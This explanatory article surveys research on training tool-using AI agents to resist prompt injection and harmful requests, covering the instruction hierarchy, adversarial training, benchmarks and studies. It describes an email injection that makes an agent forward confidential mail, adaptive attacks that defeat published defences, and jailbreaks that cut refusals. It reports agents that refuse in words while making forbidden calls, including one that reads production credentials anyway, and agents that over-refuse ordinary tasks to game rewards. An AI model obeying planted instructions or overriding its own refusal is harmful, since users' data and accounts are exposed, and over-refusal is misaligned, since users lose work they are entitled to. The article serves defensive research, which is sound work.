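# Training language models on adversarial tool-use scenarios to refuse dangerous actions

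## How tool-using models are endangered and how they are trained

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers connect these models to software tools so that their output can send an email, delete a file or move money. A language model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step, is called an agent. An agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, either because its user wants it to or because a third party has planted instructions in something the agent reads.

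Adversarial training is one of the main countermeasures. Developers collect or generate inputs chosen to make the model fail, decide what it should have done, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until failures become rare. The method comes from image recognition, where the correct answer is the right label. Correct behaviour is harder to define for an agent, because refusing is often wrong.

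### The agent loop

An office assistant with access to a mailbox might receive a message from its developer listing three tools, which read an email, draft a reply and forward a message. If the user asks for replies to the week's meeting requests, the model first outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text such as `read_email(4)`, which the program around the model recognises and executes. The program adds the text of the email to the context, which is everything the model receives as input, and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) used a simple loop of this kind in its main tests of harmful agent behaviour.

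*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes the loop more formally. An episode starts from a state of the environment, here the current mailbox. Each tool call may change that state, and the episode succeeds if a check of the final state shows that the agent fulfilled the request. Tool results are the only part of the context that comes from sources the agent has no reason to trust.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the example of an email assistant to explain the danger. One of the emails looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains white text, invisible to the user, with an instruction to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting any replies. The model receives this text in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. Special markers show which part came from whom, but as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al.,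 2024) points out, language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the attack works, the agent forwards the emails and then drafts the replies the user asked for, so the user has no reason to look further.

### Two dangers and the right response to each

The mailbox example, in which the user is innocent and the harm comes from a third party, is an indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this attack against Bing's chat service and code-completion engines, and argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. Early attacks were crude commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, with planted text that reads like routine business mail and gives the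 agent a plausible reason to act. Detecting such text with a filter for suspicious phrases is close to lie detection, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

A harmful request comes from the user, who might ask an assistant to write a series of threatening messages to a former colleague or search a mailbox for material to use in a fraud. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 such tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, each requiring between two and eight different tools. Every task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport and the harmless one is to report a lost passport to a consulate, so an agent that refuses every request involving passports does badly on the harmless half. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation does not reliably make it refuse them when it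 can call tools.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the developer. The user tries to override the application's rules, for instance to extract a secret that the developer told the model to keep. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as fiction, to get it past the model's safety training.

An assistant should refuse the whole task when the task itself is harmful. In the mailbox injection, the user asked for something ordinary, so the assistant should ignore the planted text and finish the replies, perhaps with a note to the user about what it found. If it abandoned the job whenever it met a planted instruction, anyone who could email the user could stop it from working. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) prefer that a model ignore the illegitimate instruction where possible and refuse only if there is no other way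 to proceed.

An agent can sometimes carry out part of a request and refuse the rest. If the user wants meeting requests answered and a colleague's medical details sent round the office, the agent can do the first and decline the second. Other actions are harmless or disastrous depending on facts missing from the context. Suppose a known client asks for the confidential agenda ahead of a meeting. The user may well want it sent, but the agent should ask first. OpenAI built a version of this into ChatGPT as a safeguard outside the model. When the system detects that information from the conversation is about to reach a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent look for another route. Whether an action can be undone also matters. A user can delete a bad draft but cannot take back a forwarded email, and OpenAI's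 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's published rules for model behaviour, lists a preference for reversible steps among its considerations for agents. Asking also has a drawback, since an agent that seeks permission to open each email saves the user little work.

### Whose instructions count

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of these attacks to the lack of privilege levels in language models. An operating system gives some programs full rights and others limited rights, but language models, they argued, executed every instruction as though it had full rights. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions to determine which one the model should follow in a conflict. OpenAI's present version ranks system messages from the model's provider highest, followed by the application's developer, the user, and tool output.

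Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a set of training tasks from OpenAI, turned the ranking into a rule. Write $R_0$ for everything the model could answer, and $A_k$ for the answers that source number $k$, counted from the top, would accept. The choice left after that source is

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k,$$

the answers found in both sets, unless this intersection is empty. In that case the source changes nothing, and $R_k = R_{k-1}$.

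Each source may narrow the model's options, as long as at least one remains. If the user wants replies only in English and an email contains an instruction to answer only in French, no reply can satisfy both, so the model disregards the email's instruction.

Applied literally, though, the rule does not stop the forwarding attack unless some higher-ranked message already forbids sending mail that nobody requested. Drafting replies and forwarding confidential mail are compatible, so the intersection is not empty and the planted instruction remains in effect. Wallace and colleagues' stricter criterion closes this gap. It counts a lower-ranked instruction as aligned only if it shares the constraints, rules or goals of the higher-ranked ones, and it counts a merely unrelated instruction as misaligned. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish on request but should not explain the equations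 of fluid flow.

Applying the stricter criterion takes judgement, because tool output contains many instructions that serve the user. An agent answering meeting requests, for example, mostly follows instructions in emails, such as to propose two times, confirm the room or copy in a colleague. Wallace and colleagues simplified their first version by building the training data on the assumption that every instruction encountered while browsing or using tools is misaligned. Dhouib and colleagues object that a tool may legitimately return an instruction, such as to enter a confirmation code from the inbox, and that an agent trained to disregard all such instructions cannot finish the task. A ranking of sources determines which instruction takes priority in a conflict, but the model still has to work out whether a given sentence in an email conflicts with the user's purpose or is part of it.

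The instruction hierarchy helps against harmful requests only when someone ranked above the user has forbidden the act. OpenAI therefore keeps a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that a model should refuse when a user asks it to break a safety policy set in the system message, and ignore malicious instructions in a tool output.

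### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. They worked on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[W_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{with} \quad W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\, y).$$

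Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer, and $\ell_\theta$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that raises the loss most for a given model and input. $W_\theta$ is the resulting loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the data. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this average as low as possible. In the mailbox example, $x$ would be the user's request together with the clean emails, $y$ the right course of action, and $\delta$ a passage that an outsider inserts into one of the emails.

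Adversarial training depends on solving the inner problem, which is to find the attack with the highest loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that three planted passages are possible and that they give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0. A trainer whose search finds only the first two will record a worst case of 0.3 and conclude that the model is nearly safe. An incomplete search can only err in this direction, because no attack it finds can have a higher loss than the worst one.

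The search works rather well for images. The allowed changes form a small box around each picture, and the attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses each time, which suggests but does not prove that no attack of the same kind would be much worse. Even so, their model for small colour photographs reached only 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

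Attacks written in text are hard to optimise because words are discrete, so there is no small step from one to the next, and slight rewording can shift a model's behaviour a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) calls current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. It notes that one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries per attack, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. With an agent, testing an attack can also require running a whole episode of tool calls. The set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible attacks has no clear boundary, as it includes anything an outsider could plausibly write in an email.

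So trainers settle for an approximation. The simplest is a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. A closer one is to search for attacks during training, as Guo and colleagues do. A second language model, the attacker, writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, sees the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. Its last message becomes the training example. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks get harder as training goes on because it revises them against a stronger model. Nasr and colleagues conclude from past work on image recognition that models have become meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised during training, and only against the kind of attack that the search covered.

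### Three ways of changing the model

The minimax formula does not specify the loss or how to update the parameters. The three dominant methods differ in what the trainer has to supply.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written answer, so for the mailbox with the planted passage, the trainer writes out the correct sequence of tool calls and replies, then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of it. For injections, the answer can be whatever the model would have produced without the planted text, an approach Wallace and colleagues call context ignorance. Supervised fine-tuning is simple and stable, but it shows the model a good course of action with no bad one for comparison. It also covers only the situations that arise along the written path, so the model never trains on those that follow from its own mistakes.

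Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adds the comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same input $x$: a preferred answer $y_w$, here the one that drafts the replies, and a rejected answer $y_l$, the one that forwards the mail. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $p_0(y)$ the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The log-ratio $g(y) = \log\,[\,p(y)/p_0(y)\,]$ then measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer. The loss for a pair is

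$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the model to the frozen copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training then opens a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios, with $\beta = 0.1$, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes 1, $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and the loss falls to about 0.313. A gap of 10 means that the odds of the good answer against the bad one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. Because these are probabilities of whole answers, the change per token can still be small. If the entire gap came from a preferred answer of 200 tokens, each token's log-probability would have risen by only 0.05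 on average. The weight on each pair's update also falls as the gap grows, because it is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative argument, which drops from 0.5 at the start to about 0.27.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so the preferred answer can become less probable than it was before training, provided the rejected one falls further. With log-ratios of −2 and −12, the loss is still 0.313, although both answers have become less probable and the model has shifted that probability to outputs the trainer never looked at.

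Reinforcement learning dispenses with written answers. The model attempts the task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A widely used variant comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage relative to the group:

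$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the assistant makes four attempts on the mailbox with the planted passage, and each attempt earns 1 if it drafts the replies without forwarding anything and 0 otherwise. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures less probable. In the basic version, every token of an attempt shares the same advantage, so training makes a good draft in a failed attempt less probable along with the forwarding call. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Attacks that always or never work are therefore useless for training, which is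 another reason to generate attacks against the current model.

*DeepSeekMath* also compares the methods by the source of their data. Supervised fine-tuning uses selected examples, DPO usually uses answers sampled from the model before this stage of training, and reinforcement learning uses answers sampled from the current model. In an experiment that changed only the source of the samples, sampling from the current model made little difference early in training but a clear difference later, once the model had moved away from its starting point.

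Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to poorly designed rewards. An assistant rewarded only for not forwarding the mail can earn the full reward by doing nothing. Guo and colleagues identify over-refusal as a typical shortcut of this kind. They include harmless requests disguised to look forbidden, and count refusing them as a failure. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reward the model both for resisting the attack and for completing its original task.

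### What the tests measure

An agent that does nothing can earn a misleadingly good evaluation score as easily as a misleadingly high reward, so evaluators report three measures together. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share that it completes during an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

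AgentDojo, a public test by Debenedetti and colleagues, established these measures for agents. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The test pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 attacked cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for the bank. The test has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. The planted text appears where an outsider could put it, in the body of an email or a file. User tasks take up to 18 tool calls.

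Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the final state of the simulated world, such as whether the money left the account or a new message is in the outbox. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Papers define utility under attack differently, which affects comparisons between them. AgentDojo counts a run only if the agent solves the user's task and causes no adversarial side effects. Dhouib and colleagues consider only the user's task, so a run that drafts the replies and also forwards the mail would count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

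The following figures are invented. Three assistants each face 100 tasks, once clean and once with a planted instruction.

| Assistant | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| After successful training | 79% | 76% | 3% |
| Stops calling tools | 6% | 6% | 0% |

Judged by attack success rate alone, the third assistant is the best. It never forwards a confidential email because it never opens one, and its 6% comes from the few requests that need no tools. Real cases are less obvious: an agent may stop after reading the first few emails, or ask the user to do a step it could have done itself. An attacker can't exploit the actions it skips. Dhouib and colleagues therefore call it essential to report both utility figures beside the attack success rate. The drop in benign utility from the first row to the second, one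 point here, shows how much the training reduced the assistant's ability to do ordinary work.

Incompetence also makes a model look safer than it is. In AgentDojo's original runs, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions. Those scores are out of date, since every model at the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, but weakness can still be mistaken for safety in any small model.

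### Static and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the model. A static attack is a text fixed in advance without regard to the model under test, while an adaptive attacker watches how that model responds and revises the text until it works. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Many evaluations still used only the attacks that came with it.

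Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, with attacks tuned to each defence. The attacks came from gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences work only through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

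Repeated attempts explain part of such a jump. If a planted email has a 2% chance of working and an attacker can send 100 independent variants, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, about 87%. A published rate can therefore mean very different things depending on whether it measures single attempts or scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. The rate also depends on which attacks are counted. In its browser tests, Anthropic divides by the number of attacks the model encountered, so a planted page that the agent never visits isn't counted.

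Adaptive testing can prove that a defence is breakable but not that it is secure, because a failed search shows only that this attacker found nothing with this budget. The search for the inner maximum in training has the same limit. Nasr and colleagues directly compared automated search with human competitors on a selected set of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

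## Refusing in words while making the call

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse in conversation. If this training carried over to tool calls, developers could reuse their chat data instead of building simulated mailboxes and banks to teach an agent what to decline. Researchers have tested this since 2024 and found that it carries over in part, but how much varies so widely between models that developers can't rely on it without checking the actual tool calls.

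### From chatbots to agents

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm with similar chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% of the chat requests and 88.6% of the agent tasks.

AgentHarm scores each run against a hand-written checklist, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, which measures how well the model performs when it has no reason to refuse. Adding a standard jailbreak text cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% to 16.7%. The jailbreak left the model's competence intact, since it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused and 82% on the harmless ones.

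Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, most of them on imitation websites. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% when it controlled a browser. After members of the team reworded the requests, the browser figure rose to 98%. Yet giving the chat models dummy tools hardly changed their refusals, and putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request weakened refusals only in Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had trained refusals for function calls but not for whole agent episodes, with their long histories of observations and actions. In a few logs, the agent apologised and then clicked anyway. The team guessed that refusal training had rewarded the apology without requiring the model to stop.

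Those models are long out of date, and measurements have since become more precise. AgentHarm recorded refusals and harmful actions separately, so it is impossible to tell from its scores how often both occurred in one run. A chat model without tools may also say that it can't send email, which isn't an objection to the request. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses AgentHarm and counts a refusal only if the model explicitly declines because the action is harmful or disallowed.

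### A refusal and a call in the same turn

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether models would fetch a web page when asked to use it for harm. They gave seven open-weight models (models anyone can download), with 3 to 12 billion parameters, one tool that fetches a web page. The models could choose whether to call it. The user supplied an address and asked the model to open the page and do something harmful with its content. The 296 test behaviours came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and were worded plainly, with no jailbreak. In a control condition, the user asked for a summary of the same page.

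The models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the summary requests. On the harmful requests, the rate averaged about 62%, ranging from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. So harm affects whether the models call the tool, and the sensitivity of the topic doesn't fully explain the difference, because six of the seven models called almost every time when the user wanted something protective or educational on the same subject.

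Of the 1,274 calls the models made on harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn (95% interval 31.1 to 36.2). This interval is for the pooled rate and doesn't reflect the wide variation between models. The rate was 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls. Models that made more calls count for more in the pooled rate, and the unweighted average of the seven models' rates is about 28%.

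Fetching a page does no harm by itself, and a model could still decline to help after reading it. On average, 74.5% of the responses after a call were harmful, but that average includes calls made with and without a refusal. Responses can also be harmful when a model makes no call. Mistral-7B made no call on 273 requests and answered 64.5% of those harmfully from memory.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found that models could refuse in writing while making the forbidden call. They tested six frontier models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law practice, with tools that exposed protected records. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each workplace used known jailbreak techniques. Ordinary code checked every call. When the system prompt told the model to verify authorisation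 before calling any tool, 219 runs, about 5% of the total, still combined a forbidden call with a written refusal. When the prompt urged the model to use its tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in writing, or 79.3%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

The 79.3% and 33.6% figures aren't directly comparable, because Cartagena and Teixeira measured the share of refusals that came with a call, while Nawal and colleagues measured the share of calls that came with a refusal. The first study's rounded rates can be converted to the second measure. With the tool-urging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 84% of all runs and combined it with a refusal in 28%, so about a third of its runs with a forbidden call also contained a refusal. That is close to the pooled figure for the small open models. The same calculation gives between 2% and 15% for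 the other five frontier models.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that the model wrote after all its calls had finished, so a model might have looked up the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. They acknowledge this, but reply that in a real system the query is already the violation. A refusal in the same turn as the call is harder to explain as a change of mind after seeing the records.

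Another possible explanation is that the model expects access controls to stop anything improper. In one of their logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It then tried to read four production credentials anyway, giving this as its reason. The controls did block the calls in that run, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without enforcement.

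### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Agents also take dangerous actions for users who mean no harm, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether the files matter. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in three ways on 328 simulated runs that contained a risky action of this sort. When given a short description of the situation and the action, the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When given the full log of the run, they recognised it in 60% to 88% of cases. When placed in the same run just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. GPT-4o scored 99.7%, 81.1% and 9.1% on the three tests.

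The tests don't fully support such a stark contrast. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs in which an agent had already misbehaved, which lowers the third score and makes it a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave in general.

Still, the models had knowledge they were not using. Without further training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe action rose from 18.3% to 55.2% when its prompt included safety guidelines, and to 79.6% when the same model, in a separate role, reviewed each proposed action with the help of an abstract description. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers do most of their alignment training on conversations. They propose training on agent runs but did not try it.

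### Two directions inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira's dual pathway hypothesis is that text and tool calls come from partly separate decision processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the one for text. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, so Nawal and colleagues looked at the models' internal states.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. The researchers recorded this state at the last input token, just before the model starts its output. First they removed the tool and took the average state before a safety refusal, minus the average state before a compliant answer. The difference is an arrow, the text-refusal direction $d_{\text{text}}$. Then they restored the tool and, for harmful requests, subtracted the average state before no call from the average state before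 a call. This second arrow, $d_c$, is the direction for making the call. The cosine of the angle between the arrows measures how far they agree:

$$\cos(d_{\text{text}}, d_c) = \frac{d_{\text{text}} \cdot d_c}{\lVert d_{\text{text}} \rVert \, \lVert d_c \rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. "Anti-aligned" means only that the cosine was negative, as it was in all seven models. States that precede a call tend to lie away from states that precede a written refusal. This counts against the idea that the two decisions are unrelated, since unrelated directions in such a large space would usually have a cosine near zero.

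A model can refuse and make the call together even when its internal directions for refusing and calling have a negative cosine. In an invented two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the call direction is (−3, 4). Their cosine is −0.6, yet the point (1, 2) has a positive component along both. The negative cosine also doesn't establish that one decision controls the other. A third factor, such as how harmful the request appears, could push the model's state towards refusing and away from calling.

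To test for a causal link, Nawal and colleagues shifted the state along the text-refusal direction and compared the result with a shift of the same size in a random direction. The rate of harmful calls fell by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose by 11.9 points, although the two directions are anti-aligned there as well. The results for the other three models were unusable, either because the random shift had already pushed the call rate to its limit or because the model made hardly any calls. Because the researchers chose the size of the shift separately for each model, the effects show that a link exists in some models but can't be used to compare its strength across them.

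Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, reached a similar conclusion with five open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Once given tools, each model made a forbidden call on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the tool versions of the requests named specific tools. A weak refusal signal at the moment of decision predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five models. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Shifts strong enough to nearly eliminate unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

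### Training refusals without any tools

Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The data contained no tool definitions, calls or results, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. Each model received only about 60 updates.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before → after | Calls on harmless requests, before → after |
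|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

In the first three models, refusals learned purely as text reduced harmful calls by 20 to 61 points and barely affected harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar reduction but also lost almost a fifth of its harmless calls. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem and produced repeated tool-call tokens. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools altogether.

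Each row comes from a single training run with one seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. A second run might have moved Granite-3.1-8B into the successful group or Hermes-3 out of it. All seven models also shared one recipe, so a failure may be due to a poorly suited learning rate rather than a lack of transfer from text to calls. The harmless test consisted only of requests to summarise a web page. Nawal and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and treat only the first three rows as evidence that transfer can happen.

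### Whether training needs tool-use scenarios

The pilot shows that refusals learned in chat can carry over to tool calls in some models, which undercuts the strongest argument for tool-use scenarios. But the three models where this worked still made the call on 28% to 51% of plainly harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. A trainer looking only at the chat data would also have missed that the same recipe was destroying ordinary tool use in two other models. Harmless tool tasks therefore belong in the process at least as a check, and probably in the training data too, to preserve ordinary tool use.

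The case for harmful tool-use scenarios is more indirect. None of these studies trained the same model once on chat refusals and once on refused tool calls, so they cannot show that the second kind of data works better. Nawal and colleagues call for that comparison, with equal training budgets and a third group trained on both. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that their code for detecting forbidden calls could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Other researchers have made refusal a tool that the model can select like any other. The pilot's successes also involved a read-only tool, so they cannot be used to estimate results for tools that send messages or move money, where a single call can do harm before the model writes a refusal.

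## Fine-tuning on written examples of dangerous tasks: ToolSafety, SafeAgent and MCP-FBAs

Refusals learned in chat only partly carry over to tool calls, so several research groups have written dangerous tool-use tasks and fine-tuned models on those instead. Most of the work is building the training set, which needs hundreds or thousands of situations in which an agent could do harm, each with a correct answer. Collecting these from real mailboxes and bank accounts would be dangerous, so researchers use language models to invent the users, simulate the tools, write the answers and often grade the trained model.

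### Harm in a tool result

In *ToolSafety*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) began with tools and looked for ways to misuse them. From 10,088 tools in three public collections, they kept the 2,441 whose inputs or outputs could carry harmful content, such as a search function but not a currency converter. GPT-4o then wrote the text for every role. For examples of direct harm, it received a tool's description and three harm topics drawn at random from a list of sixteen, chose the topic that best suited the tool, and wrote a harmful request. It then wrote a safe refusal as the assistant.

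In what the team calls indirect harm, the user's request is innocent but the tool returns something harmful. For example, a user asks the agent to extract the text from a photograph, and the text is hate speech. GPT-4o wrote the request, the simulated result and a refusal to pass the text on. It then extended these cases into episodes of two to five tool calls, with the harmful result always in the last call. A GPT-4o filter removed about 4,100 of the first 14,068 examples, mainly because the supposed harm was not dangerous or the user had not asked for anything. The finished set has 14,290 examples: 5,668 of direct harm, 4,311 of indirect harm and 4,311 multi-step episodes.

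Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on this set mixed with 200,000 ordinary tool-use examples. They trained the baseline models on the ordinary examples alone. The table gives the share of cases each model refused, first for the baseline and then for the model trained with safety data. The first two rows come from ToolSword, a public test with 55 cases of each kind.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
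|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, one step | 74.6% → 95.0% | 76.4% → 100% |
| Harmful tool result, one step | 0% → 92.7% | 1.8% → 81.8% |
| Harmful tool result, several steps | 0.6% → 77.3% | 1.7% → 96.5% |
| Harmful tasks from AgentHarm | 10.8% → 76.1% | 18.2% → 86.9% |

Earlier safety training was also weaker against indirect and multi-step harm. A Llama model trained on ToolAlign, an older and smaller safety set, refused 82% of harmful requests, but only 33% of harmful results after one step and 14% after several. Xie and colleagues call this superficial alignment, meaning safety that holds in the simplest setting and fails in others.

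However, their multi-step test also puts the harm in a tool result. They took recorded runs of the Llama baseline, inserted harmful text into a later result, and checked whether each model's final answer was a refusal. The number of steps therefore explains little of the baseline's fall from about 75% to almost nothing, because the same model had already refused none of the harmful results that came after a single step. The ToolAlign models did worse in longer episodes, though the two tests use different harmful texts. Li, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *STAC* that harm can also be spread over several calls that each look innocent. In that case, no single result gives the agent a reason to refuse.

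Refusal is also questionable in some of these cases, since a forum moderator, for example, may need the hateful text in the photograph. The problem is more serious with prompt injections, where the agent should ignore the planted text and continue the user's task. The set includes 224 examples involving prompt injections. In a separate test with planted instructions, refusals rose from 0.6% to 76.7% for Llama and to 94.2% for Qwen. The test counts every refusal as a success and does not record whether the agent finished the user's task.

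The size of the gains depends on the baseline. Xie and colleagues reprint AgentHarm's original results, in which the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks. It refused 10.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary tool use, and 76.1% when the training also included the safety data. The two set-ups may differ in their details, and the team left the unmodified model out of their comparison because it was weak at using tools. Still, much of the improvement on AgentHarm seems to consist of refusals that the ordinary tool-use training would otherwise have removed. This helps a developer who needs such training anyway, but it does not show that the safety examples made the original model safer.

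Fine-tuning only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, Llama's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 43.7% and Qwen's from 44.4% to 43.6%. Qwen's score fell more, from 79.1% to 73.7%, on the part of the test that measures whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of the available ones fits the request.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the amount of ordinary data. With 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 dangerous ones, Llama refused 14.8% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. With ten times as many of each, it refused 2.3%, and its score on the harmful tasks also fell, from 8.6% to 5.0%. Both runs used twenty ordinary examples for each dangerous one, which is about the ratio Xie and colleagues recommend, so the improvement must have come from the larger quantity of data.

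### Safe actions other than refusal

Many accidents start with a request that an agent has no reason to refuse. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete three notes named "financialReport", and a search might find more than three possible matches. The agent should ask which notes the user means, because deleting the first three might destroy the wrong ones and refusing wouldn't help the user.

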